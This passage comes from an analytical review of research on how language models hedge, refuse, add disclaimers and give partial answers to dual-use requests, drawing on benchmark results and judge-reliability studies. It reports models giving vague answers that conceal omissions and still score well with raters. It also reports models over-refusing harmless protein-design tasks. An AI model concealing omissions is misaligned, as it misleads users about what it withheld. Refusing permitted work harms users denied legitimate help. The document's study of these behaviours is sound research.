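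GPT-4o wrote all the replies in advance. When a chatbot did not answer fully, the participant saw a direct refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, or a vague answer with no notice that anything was withheld, which the study calls partial compliance. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated difference in ratings from a full answer.

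| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with reasons | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance lowered scores less than half as much as a direct refusal did on each of these measures. The transparency result is worrying because participants rated the vague answer slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons, even though the vague answer concealed what it left out. Developers evidently can't rely on user ratings to teach a model to disclose its omissions.

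OpenAI's reward could have the same weakness. Transparency counts towards indirect helpfulness, but a reply gets a high helpfulness score if it does well on either direct or indirect helpfulness. A high-level answer that does much of what the user asked could therefore score well without mentioning the missing figures. GPT-5 did disclose the omission in the firework example, so the training doesn't always produce undisclosed omissions.

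The motive assigned to participants had almost no effect on ratings overall, but it did affect how they rated partial answers. Participants with a harmless motive rated partial answers 0.76 points less helpful than full answers, while those with a malicious motive rated them 2.08 points less helpful. This difference is desirable for safety. However, the study is an imperfect guide to dual-use requests because many of its questions were mild ("How do vaccines work?") and the researchers couldn't check whether participants stayed in their assigned roles.

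Zheng and colleagues also gave nine models the 45 questions they had written and 440 harmful-looking requests from another test set, with a harmless motive, a malicious motive or no stated motive. Partial compliance was rare in all three cases and rarest when the motive was malicious. The models often changed their replies when a request included a motive, so they were using information about intent, but it tended to affect whether they answered fully or refused openly.

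Reward models may help explain why. The researchers had five widely used reward models and GPT-4o score all five kinds of reply. Among the replies that held something back, partial compliance often ranked last, while several scorers ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. Two scorers favored full compliance with the harmful-looking requests whatever the motive. The researchers also report that, on the harmless-looking questions, the scorers shifted from favoring full and partial compliance to favoring refusals when the motive was malicious. This is hard to reconcile with partial compliance ranking last throughout.

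Nobody has shown that these particular reward models were used to train the nine models in the study, so the link between low scores and rare partial answers is only suggestive. Still, partial answers were rare where the available reward models scored them poorly, and OpenAI's models gave more of them once OpenAI's reward favored them. How often a model hedges is therefore a poor measure of how often it is unsure.

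### Why medical disclaimers faded

Caveats can change even faster than partial answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the reply said the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor didn't count.

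Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to the questions in 2022, 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 rate comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain. For images, the reported average fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the later figure doesn't match the paper's own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging those rates with the other 2025 models' rates, which were nearly all zero, gives about 10%, a much smaller decline than the one reported.

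Disclaimers nearly disappeared from answers to the same questions, which favours the style explanation. Their distribution across topics favours it too. GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 80.7% of answers about mental health but 0.3% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions. A wrong answer about drug interactions can kill, so the pattern looks more like a habit attached to sensitive topics than an estimate of harm. Developers could also have taught the model a rule for mental health in particular, which would be a category explanation.

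Developers sometimes treat caveats as a matter of style. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduces "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". OpenAI presents this as an improvement in tone and conversational flow, made in response to user feedback. If a developer can reduce caveats along with awkward phrasing, a caveat may be weak evidence of how the model assessed a request. However, OpenAI also promised more accurate answers from the same update, and those may need fewer caveats.

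The images are evidence against a pure style explanation. Sharma and colleagues found that models added disclaimers more often when interpreting high-risk images, such as malignant skin lesions and chest X-rays showing pneumonia, than low-risk ones. The user's wording was the same for every image of a given type ("What does my mammogram mean?"), so something in the image must have affected the reply. GPT-4 Turbo included a disclaimer for 34% of all mammograms but 52% of those in the most suspicious category. A habit triggered only by the topic of mammograms couldn't produce that difference, but a looser style explanation could account for it if alarming words in the model's own description of the image tend to trigger a disclaimer.

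GPT-4 Turbo's disclaimers look like a response to severity, and they don't clearly point to uncertainty. Its disclaimer rate rose as mammograms became more suspicious and was highest at the top of the scale, even though a highly suspicious mammogram should leave a competent reader in less doubt than a borderline one.

The relationship between disclaimers and diagnostic accuracy seems to fit the uncertainty explanation better. More accurate models added fewer disclaimers to images, with a correlation of −0.64 overall and −0.70 for mammograms. The correlations for skin images and chest X-rays were weaker and not statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if disclaimers reflect uncertainty and less accurate models are more uncertain. But the correlation is across models, and newer models tend to be both more accurate and less likely to add disclaimers, so release date alone could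 produce it. A better test would be whether the same model adds more disclaimers to the images it gets wrong, and Sharma and colleagues suggest comparing disclaimers with models' confidence scores. Even a positive result would concern doubt about a diagnosis, which is different from doubt about whether helping the user would do harm.

### What developers' written rules ask for

OpenAI added safe completion to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, in September 2025, about a month after GPT-5 was released. It expected the change to make replies near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent.

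The overview in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says models should follow instructions except in "specific categories that require refusal or safe completion". It lists clarifying questions as a remedy for misunderstanding what the user wants, and expressions of uncertainty as a remedy for mistakes in carrying out a task, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. The document therefore treats safe completion as a response to certain types of request and doubt as a reason for other kinds of reply, but actual models may not separate the two so clearly.

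That version also has a disclosure rule, under which a model that can't fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly and then try to follow the remaining instructions, with some allowance for confidential information. A model that withholds the firework figures should therefore tell the user it is doing so. The vague answers in Zheng and colleagues' study would break this rule. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

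OpenAI reorganised the document again on 29 October 2026, around five values that include minimising harm and being honest and transparent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company removed most of its detailed style guidance and now wants models to use judgement when they don't fully understand what a person wants. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model helping someone compare job offers relies on priorities the person mentioned earlier, but makes those assumptions visible so the person can correct them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi takes the new text to mean that models should seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives. News coverage of the revision doesn't mention safe completion, so it is unclear whether the 2025 wording survives.

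Anthropic also guides its Claude models with a written constitution. thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. An approach based on character might leave more of the decision about a dual-use request to the model's judgement, while explicit rules make it easier for a model to hedge on whole categories of request.

Training models to act sensibly on an incomplete understanding of the user would give them a more direct reason to represent doubt than the safe-completion reward does. OpenAI has not reached that stage. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised guidelines, and that it is still exploring training methods to help them learn the guidelines' principles.

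## What models do when the same task is asked with different risk or intent

Developers' rules and rewards describe what should affect a model's answers. To find out what affects them in practice, researchers compare the model's answers to different requests, but most such comparisons are hard to interpret. Suppose a model fully answers a question about baking bread but hedges on the firework question. The firework question is more dangerous, but it is also more technical and probably rarer in the training data, and any of these differences could explain the hedge.

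Matched prompts keep the task the same and change only its risk or the user's stated purpose. If a model gives the figures to someone who runs a licensed display but withholds them from someone who mentions no purpose, the topic can't explain the difference. As with any added context, though, a different answer wouldn't prove that the model had been in doubt.

### The same protein-design task with more dangerous targets

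*RefusalBench*, built by Weidener and colleagues and run in May 2026, has 47 sets of three prompts, with the same protein-design task but a different target in each prompt. The benign target is an ordinary human protein. The borderline target comes from an organism that needs a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. The dual-use target is a toxin, or comes from an organism that is under the strictest US controls or needs the highest level of containment. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a human growth-factor receptor, a tuberculosis protein or a staphylococcal toxin, depending on the prompt.

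The matching is only approximate. The prompts in that set name different software, and the toxin version asks for tighter binding than the human one. Tighter binding is harder to achieve, so a model might add a caveat for scientific reasons. The toxin version also labels its target a "select agent", so a model could react to the phrase alone, although the researchers report that no technical keyword is exclusive to one risk level. The risk label also describes the target, not the user's intent, and a protein that binds a toxin could be a way to neutralise it.

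Nineteen models, each instructed to act as a helpful computational biology assistant, answered each prompt five times. A panel of judge models from companies other than the tested model's rated each reply on a five-level scale: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-responsive. Indirect refusal covers replies that deflect or answer a narrower version of the task, so it counts as a hedged answer here, along with partial compliance. The table gives the results by risk level for 18 of the models.

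| Target | Refused or non-responsive | Hedged | Hedged share of the other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 20.0% | 18.0% | 22.5% |
| Borderline | 33.6% | 16.7% | 25.2% |
| Dual-use | 41.8% | 13.5% | 23.2% |

Refusals doubled between the benign and the dual-use targets, while hedged answers became slightly rarer. Excluding refusals, roughly a quarter of replies were hedged for every target (last column), which suggests that refusals replaced hedged and unhedged answers at similar rates. Weidener and colleagues instead interpret the results as models replacing hedges with refusals as risk rises. The flat average could hide changes within individual models, because the models that refuse most contribute fewer replies at the higher risk levels. Even so, models hedged at least as often about human proteins as about toxins, which is hard to explain if most of those hedges express doubt about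 harm.

The models differed greatly. The table shows how seven of them replied to the dual-use prompts, excluding non-responsive replies. The last column shows how often each refused a separate set of 15 prompts that explicitly ask for help making something more harmful.

| Model | Full | Partial | Indirect refusal | Direct refusal | Refused plainly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2% | 64.3% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 96.0% |
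| DeepSeek R1 | 59.1% | 36.2% | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 58.3% | 32.8% | 4.3% | 2.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.8% | 21.3% | 14.9% | 27.2% | 10.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.2% | 2.1% | 0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 96.2% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 9.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1 gave the most partial answers, but only Gemini reliably refused the plainly harmful prompts. Models that often give partial answers can therefore differ in how sensitive they are to harm.

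Claude's refusals may come from a filter outside the model. Of the refusals from Anthropic's four models, 99.8% received the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues attribute them to the service as a whole, which may include such a filter. If a filter produced the refusals, they aren't evidence about the model's internal state.

Nine of the 18 frontier models hedged but helped, meaning they refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial answers to at least a tenth. The count excludes Llama 3.3 70B, an open model included for comparison. Weidener and colleagues report that these nine gave significantly more partial answers than the two models that mostly complied (p = 0.045). That test adds no evidence, because they had sorted the models into the two groups by their rate of partial answers.

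### What the partial answers gave as their reason

The nine models gave 540 partial answers to the dual-use prompts. The judges also assigned each reply one of 16 codes for its stated reason. Only 175 of the 540 (32.4%) received a code for safety policy, dual-use concern or biosecurity concern. The paper's discussion says these answers combine an explicit acknowledgement of risk with procedural help, but by the paper's own count, this description fits only about a third of them.

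The paper doesn't report how the other 365 divide among the remaining codes. Many are probably ordinary scientific caveats. The codes include uncertainty, missing information, outdated knowledge and inability to do the task, and a careful biologist would attach all of those to a protein design that nobody has tested in a laboratory. The hedged answers about human proteins also suggest ordinary scientific caution, since those requests carried little risk of harm.

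Some of the 365 could still concern harm. The 32.4% leaves out the separate codes for ethical objections, legal restrictions and referral to a professional such as a biosafety officer. A model might also leave out a step because it is dangerous but blame missing information, and the judges would then code the missing information. The codes can also overcount harm, because a stock sentence about biosafety gets a safety code whether or not the model assessed anything. Since the codes record the reasons stated in the replies, the share of these hedges that had to do with harm could be higher or lower than 32.4%.

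Comparing responses within each set would narrow this down. If DeepSeek R1 attaches the same caveats to the human receptor as to the toxin, the caveats about the toxin have little to do with misuse. The data would allow that comparison, but Weidener and colleagues don't report it.

Five models answered 36 of the prompts again under four alternative standing instructions. One of these told the model to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop harmful biological agents, and ended "When in doubt, refuse." Under that instruction, Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate on these prompts rose to 86.7%, from 0.6% under the original instruction. Mistral Large 3's rose from 0.6% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek R1's from 0% to 31.1%.

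Only two-thirds of the 36 prompts involve borderline or dual-use targets, so Nova Pro must have refused at least 60% of the requests about ordinary human proteins as well. The instruction probably made it refuse most requests that sounded like biology, though it may have assessed those requests as doubtful all along without acting on that assessment. The requests themselves hadn't changed, so the form of a model's reply depends heavily on its instructions and is a poor guide to how it assessed the request.

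### The same task with a different purpose

*OpenSafeIntent*, a July 2026 benchmark by Uppaal and colleagues, varies the user's purpose instead of the target. It has 115 prompt sets covering areas such as fraud, privacy, hazardous substances and computer security. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them and sent back any whose intent was unclear in the wrong way. Four human annotators then agreed that every retained set kept to one topic, and accepted the dual-use prompts as dual-use in 97.8% of their judgements.

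The table repeats the earlier figures on how the 20 models replied to the dual-use prompts, without the few refusals. The last column is the share of each kind of reply multiplied by its unsafe rate. It is approximate because both figures are averages over models.

| Reply to dual-use prompt | Share of replies | Rated unsafe | Unsafe replies as a share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level answer | 22.01% | 58.14% | 12.8% |
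| Safer reframing | 54.18% | 18.65% | 10.1% |
| Direct answer | 21.60% | 52.06% | 11.2% |

Safer reframings had a low unsafe rate, but they were so common that they made up nearly a third of the unsafe replies. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on abstraction to make an answer safe.

That is good advice, but it doesn't fully explain why high-level answers were unsafe more often than direct ones, since removing detail shouldn't make an answer more dangerous. Perhaps the models answered the milder requests directly and gave high-level answers to the worse ones. If so, something related to risk influenced how they answered, which would be evidence against a pure style explanation. Researchers could check by having one model answer each request in all three ways and comparing the unsafe rates.

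The purpose of a request had a surprisingly small effect on helpfulness. Uppaal and colleagues grade helpfulness from 1 to 4 and rescale it to 0 to 1. When a model replied safely to both the benign and the dual-use version of a request, helpfulness was only 0.04 lower for the dual-use version. If hedges expressed doubt about the user, a clearly innocent purpose should have increased helpfulness by more.

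The grader probably understates the difference, though. It marked replies to benign prompts 0.61 grades lower than human raters did, and replies to dual-use prompts 0.44 grades lower. Correcting for this would add about 0.06 to the gap, assuming the four grades are evenly spaced on the new scale. A gap of 0.1 is still modest, and it excludes cases where the dual-use reply was unsafe.

Uppaal and colleagues report how often models reframed, generalised or answered directly, but only for the dual-use prompts. Figures for all three versions would be more useful. If reframing disappeared when the user stated a harmless purpose, the hedge would depend on intent. If reframing stayed at around 54%, the hedge would seem to be a response to the topic.

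Models most often stayed safe across all three versions of a task when it asked for a plan or procedure. They did markedly worse on requests for explanations or troubleshooting, where the harmful part of an answer is less obvious. This suggests that models detect a dangerous-looking form of request, such as one for step-by-step instructions, more reliably than dangerous content.

### Small changes of wording

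Each dual-use prompt has five wordings, which test whether a model treats the same ambiguous request consistently. Of these sets of five, 53.24% received only safe replies, 21.39% only unsafe ones, and 25.37% both. Uppaal and colleagues describe this as instability near the safety boundary.

Replies to the same task were also quite consistent. About two-thirds of the replies to dual-use prompts were safe. If each reply had an independent two-in-three chance of being safe, only 13% of sets would be uniformly safe and about 86% would be mixed. The actual sets are far more consistent than that, so something about the task itself, and not only its wording, determines most of the outcomes.

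Some of the mixed sets may also be due to chance. Most of the models ran at their default temperature, which lets them pick less likely words, so the same wording might have produced a safe reply once and an unsafe one the next time. Five smaller models run by the researchers always chose the most probable token. Even among these models' safe replies, the most and least helpful replies in a set differed in helpfulness by an average of 0.15 to 0.25, compared with 0.15 for all 20 models. Wording can therefore change how much help a model gives without random sampling, although inconsistent grading could contribute to the gap.

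The models' replies also varied in different ways. GPT-5.4 had an average gap of 0.27 over all replies but only 0.08 over safe ones, so its replies differed mainly in whether they were unsafe (which sets the score to zero). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 0.32 over all replies and 0.23 over safe ones, so even its safe replies to the same question could differ considerably in how much they told the user.

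A set can be mixed even if the model didn't change its approach. For example, a model could give a high-level answer to all five wordings but include one dangerous detail in the third. Uppaal and colleagues would count that as a safety flip, even though the model hedged every time. To learn whether hedging is stable, we would need to know how often the kind of reply changes between paraphrases.

### Failures of recognition and of execution

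A model can give an unsafe answer to a dual-use request because it didn't recognise the risk, or because it recognised the risk and still answered too fully. Uppaal and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes by showing each model every dual-use prompt it had answered unsafely, without its earlier reply. They asked the model whether an unrestricted answer, a constrained answer or a refusal would be appropriate.

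If the model chose an unrestricted answer, Uppaal and colleagues counted the original reply as a detection failure. If it chose a constrained answer or a refusal, they counted a policy-execution failure, since the model had apparently detected the need to hold something back. Both kinds were common, and their proportions varied widely between models without tracking the overall rate of unsafe replies. GPT-5.4's failures were more often in execution, which they connect with its safe-completion training, since that would have trained it to recognize when an answer needs limits.

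Execution failures resemble one version of the conflict explanation, in which a model reaches a judgement that its reply doesn't follow. But the test gives only weak evidence that the model had reached any judgement while it was answering. The follow-up question mentions constrained answers and refusals, so it prompts the model to think about safety, which the original request may not have done. The model may reach that judgement only when asked, just as a driver who forgot to check a mirror can tell an examiner afterwards that they should have checked it.

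The model's activations depend on all the text in its context, so asking it about the right response strategy also produces different activations from asking it for help. Information about risk that is easy to read from the activations in one case could be hard to detect or absent in the other.

The test also lacks a control, because Uppaal and colleagues questioned the models only about prompts that had led to unsafe replies. A model that recommends a constrained answer to almost every request, even harmless ones, would seem to recognise every risk. Asking the same question about the existing benign versions of the prompts would reveal this. Asking it about dual-use prompts that the model had answered safely would show whether its stated judgement is related to its behaviour.

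The names of the two categories also don't quite fit. A model might give an unrestricted answer because it noticed the possible misuse but judged that the benefits outweighed it, in which case it disagreed with the grader rather than failing to detect the risk. Many apparent execution failures could also be mistakes about which details are dangerous. More than half of the high-level answers were unsafe, although a model that gives a high-level answer has usually constrained itself in some way. It may have followed its policy but misjudged which details were safe to include. Sorting both kinds of failure by type of reply would show how many cases fit this description.

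All the cases begin with an unsafe reply, so the test provides little evidence about successful hedges. A model that gave a safe, vague answer never received the follow-up question, so we don't learn whether it had identified the request as risky or was just being vague.

### How far to trust the judges

All these results depend on automatic judges, which judge hedged answers less reliably than plain refusals. Weidener and colleagues compared their panel with a simple classifier that looks for refusal phrases. The two agreed on whether a reply was a refusal in 97.3% of 150 cases. In the other four, the phrase classifier missed a hedged refusal. This may help explain why GPT-5.4 Mini seemed to refuse dual-use prompts more often than plainly harmful ones. The model often refuses indirectly, and the researchers used the phrase classifier for the plainly harmful prompts.

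Agreement among the three judges was high, with a mean score of 0.887, where 1 is perfect. In 257 of 12,684 cases, they gave three different labels. Weidener and colleagues say the judges disagreed there only about the type of refusal, because 256 of those cases ended up with a refusal or non-responsive label. But they resolve such ties by keeping the most restrictive label. The three most restrictive of the five possible labels are the two kinds of refusal and non-responsive, so any three different labels must include at least one of them. The rule would therefore produce this result even if one judge chose full compliance and another chose partial answer.

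Those cases are 2% of the total, so they barely affect the refusal rates. For hedged answers, the boundary between full and partial compliance is the important one, but the paper doesn't report agreement for it separately. In the follow-up experiment on standing instructions, a replacement judge gave the label "non-responsive" to 58.1% of the replies it graded, although many of them were long technical answers. The researchers noticed this and excluded the label from their refusal count.

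Uppaal and colleagues used a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the 20 models tested. They compared its scores with those of the four annotators on Llama 3.3 70B's replies to 120 prompts. Harm scores run from 0 to 3. In the table, error is the average distance from the mean human score, and the human figure is the distance between one annotator's score and the average of the other three.

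| Prompt | Judge's error | One human's error | Judge's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Dual-use | 0.78 | 0.56 | −0.71 |
| Malicious | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.08 |

The judge's harm scores were close to human level on average, as the paper says, but on dual-use prompts the judge did worse than a single annotator. It rated replies to those prompts as much less harmful than people did, and nearly all its error was in that direction, so the real unsafe rates are probably higher than reported. If the judge underrates harm equally in high-level answers and reframings, the contrast between them should hold. But if it underrates harm more when a reply announces a safer task, the 18.65% for reframings could be far too low. The comparison with human ratings covers only one model's replies, and the annotators were computer science undergraduates, not specialists in the dangerous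 subjects. They also disagreed with one another about twice as much on dual-use prompts as on the others.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, instead measures whether a judge sticks to its verdict. Nine models judged difficult or borderline items in 14 tasks, including deciding whether a reply hedges and whether it complies with the request. The replies in those two tasks answered political questions, such as requests to evaluate the evidence for a policy, so the results may not carry over to dual-use requests. The table shows how often judges changed from their first verdict. On the five-point scale, a change generally means a move of at least two points.

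| Label | Identical prompt repeated | Irrelevant random text added | Repeated claims that three reviewers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged or not | 0.1% | 0.1% | 54.0% |
| Hedging, five points | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Complied or not | 8.0% | 11.8% | 69.2% |
| Compliance, five points | 8.3% | 11.6% | 50.2% |

When left alone, judges were almost perfectly consistent about whether a reply hedges. They were less consistent about whether it complies, which is harder to judge because it requires comparing the reply with what the user wanted. The hedging rubric covers only caveats, statements of uncertainty and opposing arguments, so a judge that applies it reliably can still miss a reply that leaves out the dangerous figures without adding a caveat.

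The last column matters less for benchmarks, where nobody argues with the judge, but it shows that a judge may give consistent verdicts and still change them when challenged. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge in *OpenSafeIntent*, was the least resistant of the nine on the yes-or-no hedging question, keeping its verdict only 12.5% of the time on average across the different kinds of pressure. On that question, 87.5% of changed verdicts moved towards "hedged", while on the five-point scale only 27.8% moved towards more hedging.

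A judge's small inconsistencies can add up when a result depends on several verdicts. Averaged over its tasks in *Jagged Judges*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 2.1% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again and 5.7% when the prompt contained random text. If each of the five verdicts on a set of paraphrases were independently wrong at these rates, between 10% (1 − 0.979⁵) and 25% (1 − 0.943⁵) of sets with uniform replies would look mixed. The true effect is probably smaller, because unstable verdicts tend to cluster on a few hard items, but some of the 25.37% of sets scored as mixed may reflect the judge's errors rather than differences in the models' replies.

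A judge that gives stable verdicts can still be wrong, and the political replies have no agreed correct labels to check it against. Definitions of compliance also conflict, since the yes-or-no rubric in *Jagged Judges* counts a reply that meets half the request as compliant, whereas *WildGuard* counts it as a refusal. One inexpensive safeguard is to use several different judges and check where they disagree. In *Jagged Judges*, disagreement among the nine models was a better predictor of which verdicts would later change than repeating the question to one judge.

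### Behaviour and the four explanations

Among the replies that weren't refusals, about a quarter were hedged whether the target was a human receptor or a toxin. A habit of adding caveats to technical biology would produce that pattern, so the evidence on hedging fits the style explanation. That explanation can't account for why refusals rose with the danger of the target, but refusals aren't hedges.

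The clearest support for the category explanation comes from refusals. On requests about harmless human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 83.6% of enzyme-design tasks but only 10.1% of structure-prediction tasks. The refusals seem to follow a rule about the kind of task, since the proteins gave little reason for doubt, although a filter may be applying that rule. For hedges, the evidence is only suggestive and comes from differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to most of the dual-use biology prompts, while Amazon Nova Pro answered nearly all of them in full. The prompts were equally ambiguous for both, so ambiguity alone can't explain the hedges. The models could differ in how uncertain they are, or they could just have learned different replies.

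When a model replies differently to paraphrases of the same request, the conflict explanation fits, since a small change of wording could be enough to switch the model between helping and refusing. The other explanations fit about as well. The new wording might push the model's uncertainty past a threshold, the paraphrases might fall on different sides of a category's irregular boundary, or a different word might trigger a different habit.

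If the uncertainty explanation is right, hedging should peak when the purpose of a request is unclear and become less common as the purpose becomes clearly harmless or clearly harmful. Neither benchmark tests this directly. Three versions of each request are enough for a rough test, if researchers report the kinds of reply for all of them. Six or seven versions, each making a harmful purpose a little more likely, would be better. A gradual rise and fall in hedging would favour the uncertainty explanation, while a sudden switch from one kind of reply to another would favour the category explanation.

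Even a smooth curve wouldn't be conclusive, because the safe-completion reward can favor the same partial answer whether or not the model is unsure about the user. A model that had learned to rate each request on a single scale from harmless to forbidden, and to give less detail for higher ratings, could produce the same curve as a model that was unsure about the user. The two models would give the same replies to every prompt and differ only in their activations.

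## Whether models can predict and explain their own hedging

Researchers can also ask a model why it hedged. This takes less effort than reading activations, and it is possible even when developers keep the model's internals private. But a model's account of its own behaviour can be correct without being based on its internal state, because general knowledge of how chatbots respond may be enough to produce it.

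### Predicting a refusal

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests. The requests cover ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and five harm levels: clearly safe, edgy but benign, borderline, likely harmful and clearly harmful. The borderline level has 100 requests and the others have 50 each. Each request has three wordings, which makes 900 trials for most models.

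In each trial, the model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, and rated its confidence and the request's harmfulness from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation. A classifier labelled the reply as a full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Gondil's main analysis counts both kinds of refusal as "refused" and both kinds of compliance as "complied".

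Accuracy alone can mislead, because a model that usually complies can score well by always predicting compliance. Gondil therefore uses signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a leaning towards one answer. A hit is a predicted refusal that happens, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that doesn't. Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

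c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, with z(0.5) = 0. A negative c means that the model leans towards predicting refusal.

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had 60 false alarms and 3 misses. Gondil doesn't report how often the model refused, but about 235 refusals in 900 replies fits the other figures. Using that estimate and a small correction for extreme rates, the hit rate is 0.985 and the false-alarm rate is 0.091. This gives d′ = 2.17 + 1.34 = 3.51 and c = −½(2.17 − 1.34) = −0.42, so the model distinguished well between requests it would and wouldn't refuse, but predicted refusal too often.

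| Model | Accuracy | d′ | c | Predictions at top confidence | Accuracy at top confidence | Accuracy below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 65.2% | 96.4% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 | 85.4% | 98.3% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 | 87.0% | 89.8% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 79.1% | 76.3% | 94% |

The last column follows from the others. Llama's results are hard to use because they conflict. Its accuracy, d′ and c together imply that it refused about 8% of the time, but its accuracy on different groups of requests implies a rate closer to 40%.

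The Claude scores are high, but a simple rule would probably have predicted Sonnet 4's refusals as well as Sonnet 4 did. The rule is to predict refusal for the top two harm levels and compliance for the rest, which would have been right about 93% of the time. This estimate uses the refusal rates Gondil reports, 0.3% for borderline requests and 57% for likely harmful ones. These rates probably describe Sonnet 4, since they add up to its 235 or so refusals if it refused nearly all the clearly harmful requests. Sonnet 4 did much better than the rule on likely harmful requests, where it was wrong 20.7% of the time against the rule's 43%, but it lost that advantage on borderline requests by predicting refusals that didn't happen.

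### What the confidence scores measure

GPT-5.2 made 80 of its 100 errors at top confidence. Gondil reasonably calls this overconfidence, but the model gave top confidence to 87% of all its predictions. If its confidence had been unrelated to its accuracy, about 87 of the errors would have come at top confidence, so its confidence was slightly informative. Sonnet 4.5's confidence was much more informative, with an error rate of about 2% at top confidence and 20% below it.

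In both results, the models stated how sure they were of their own next response, not how uncertain they were about harm. A model that always answers ignition questions in general terms could predict its reply with complete confidence and still be completely unsure whether it was talking to a hobbyist. Low confidence is ambiguous too, since a model might be certain that a request is moderately harmful but unsure which side of its threshold the request falls on.

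### Why the middle looks empty

Gondil finds that self-prediction gets worse near the boundary, among requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. Accuracy there was 75% to 79% for the Claude models and 66% to 69% for GPT-5.2. A model that refuses one of three wordings but makes the same prediction for all three can be right at most 67% of the time, so some of this drop is unavoidable. GPT-5.2 did about as well as fixed predictions would. The Claude models did better, so their predictions must sometimes have changed correctly with the wording.

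The reported 40% to 75% fall in sensitivity is less trustworthy. Gondil calculates d′ separately for requests that a model almost never refused. Each request had only three wordings, so "almost never" means never, and this group contains no hits or misses. The correction for extreme rates then sets the hit rate to (0 + 0.5)/(0 + 1) = 0.5, whatever the model's ability, so d′ depends only on the false-alarm rate. GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate of 3.6% gives a d′ of about 1.80, very close to the 1.78 that Gondil reports as its sensitivity for safe requests.

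The number of wordings also undermines Gondil's conclusion that models' behaviour is rarely truly ambiguous. Gondil bases this on finding at most one request per model with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, but three replies can only produce rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A model that refused at random half the time would also leave that band empty. Gondil reports a single exception, a 50% refusal rate for Sonnet 4.5 on a question about explosives, but three replies can't produce that rate. Some trials are probably missing, since the stated total of 3,754 is 16 short of the sum for the four models.

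In the paper, GPT-5.2 treated 75 of the 300 requests inconsistently, compared with 32 to 38 for the Claude models. These counts could reflect random variation between replies or differences in wording. If GPT-5.2 had an even chance of refusing a request, its three replies would still match a quarter of the time, so we would expect 100 such requests to produce 75 inconsistent results. We would also see 75 if GPT-5.2 always treated a given wording the same way and 75 requests had wordings on both sides of its threshold. Running each wording 20 times would distinguish these possibilities.

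Models could still be uncertain even if no request had an intermediate refusal rate after 20 runs. A model that hedged every time would have a refusal rate of 0% or 100%, depending on whether the classifier counts hedges as refusals.

### What happens to the partial answers

The classifier had two labels for partial answers, but the models could only answer yes or no when predicting whether they would refuse. Neither answer fits a response that withholds the firework figures but offers a supplier checklist. Gondil checked how much this matters by counting only full refusals as refusals. Prediction accuracy changed by 15 to 32 points for the Claude and GPT models, and by 0.3 points for Llama, which rarely gave partial refusals.

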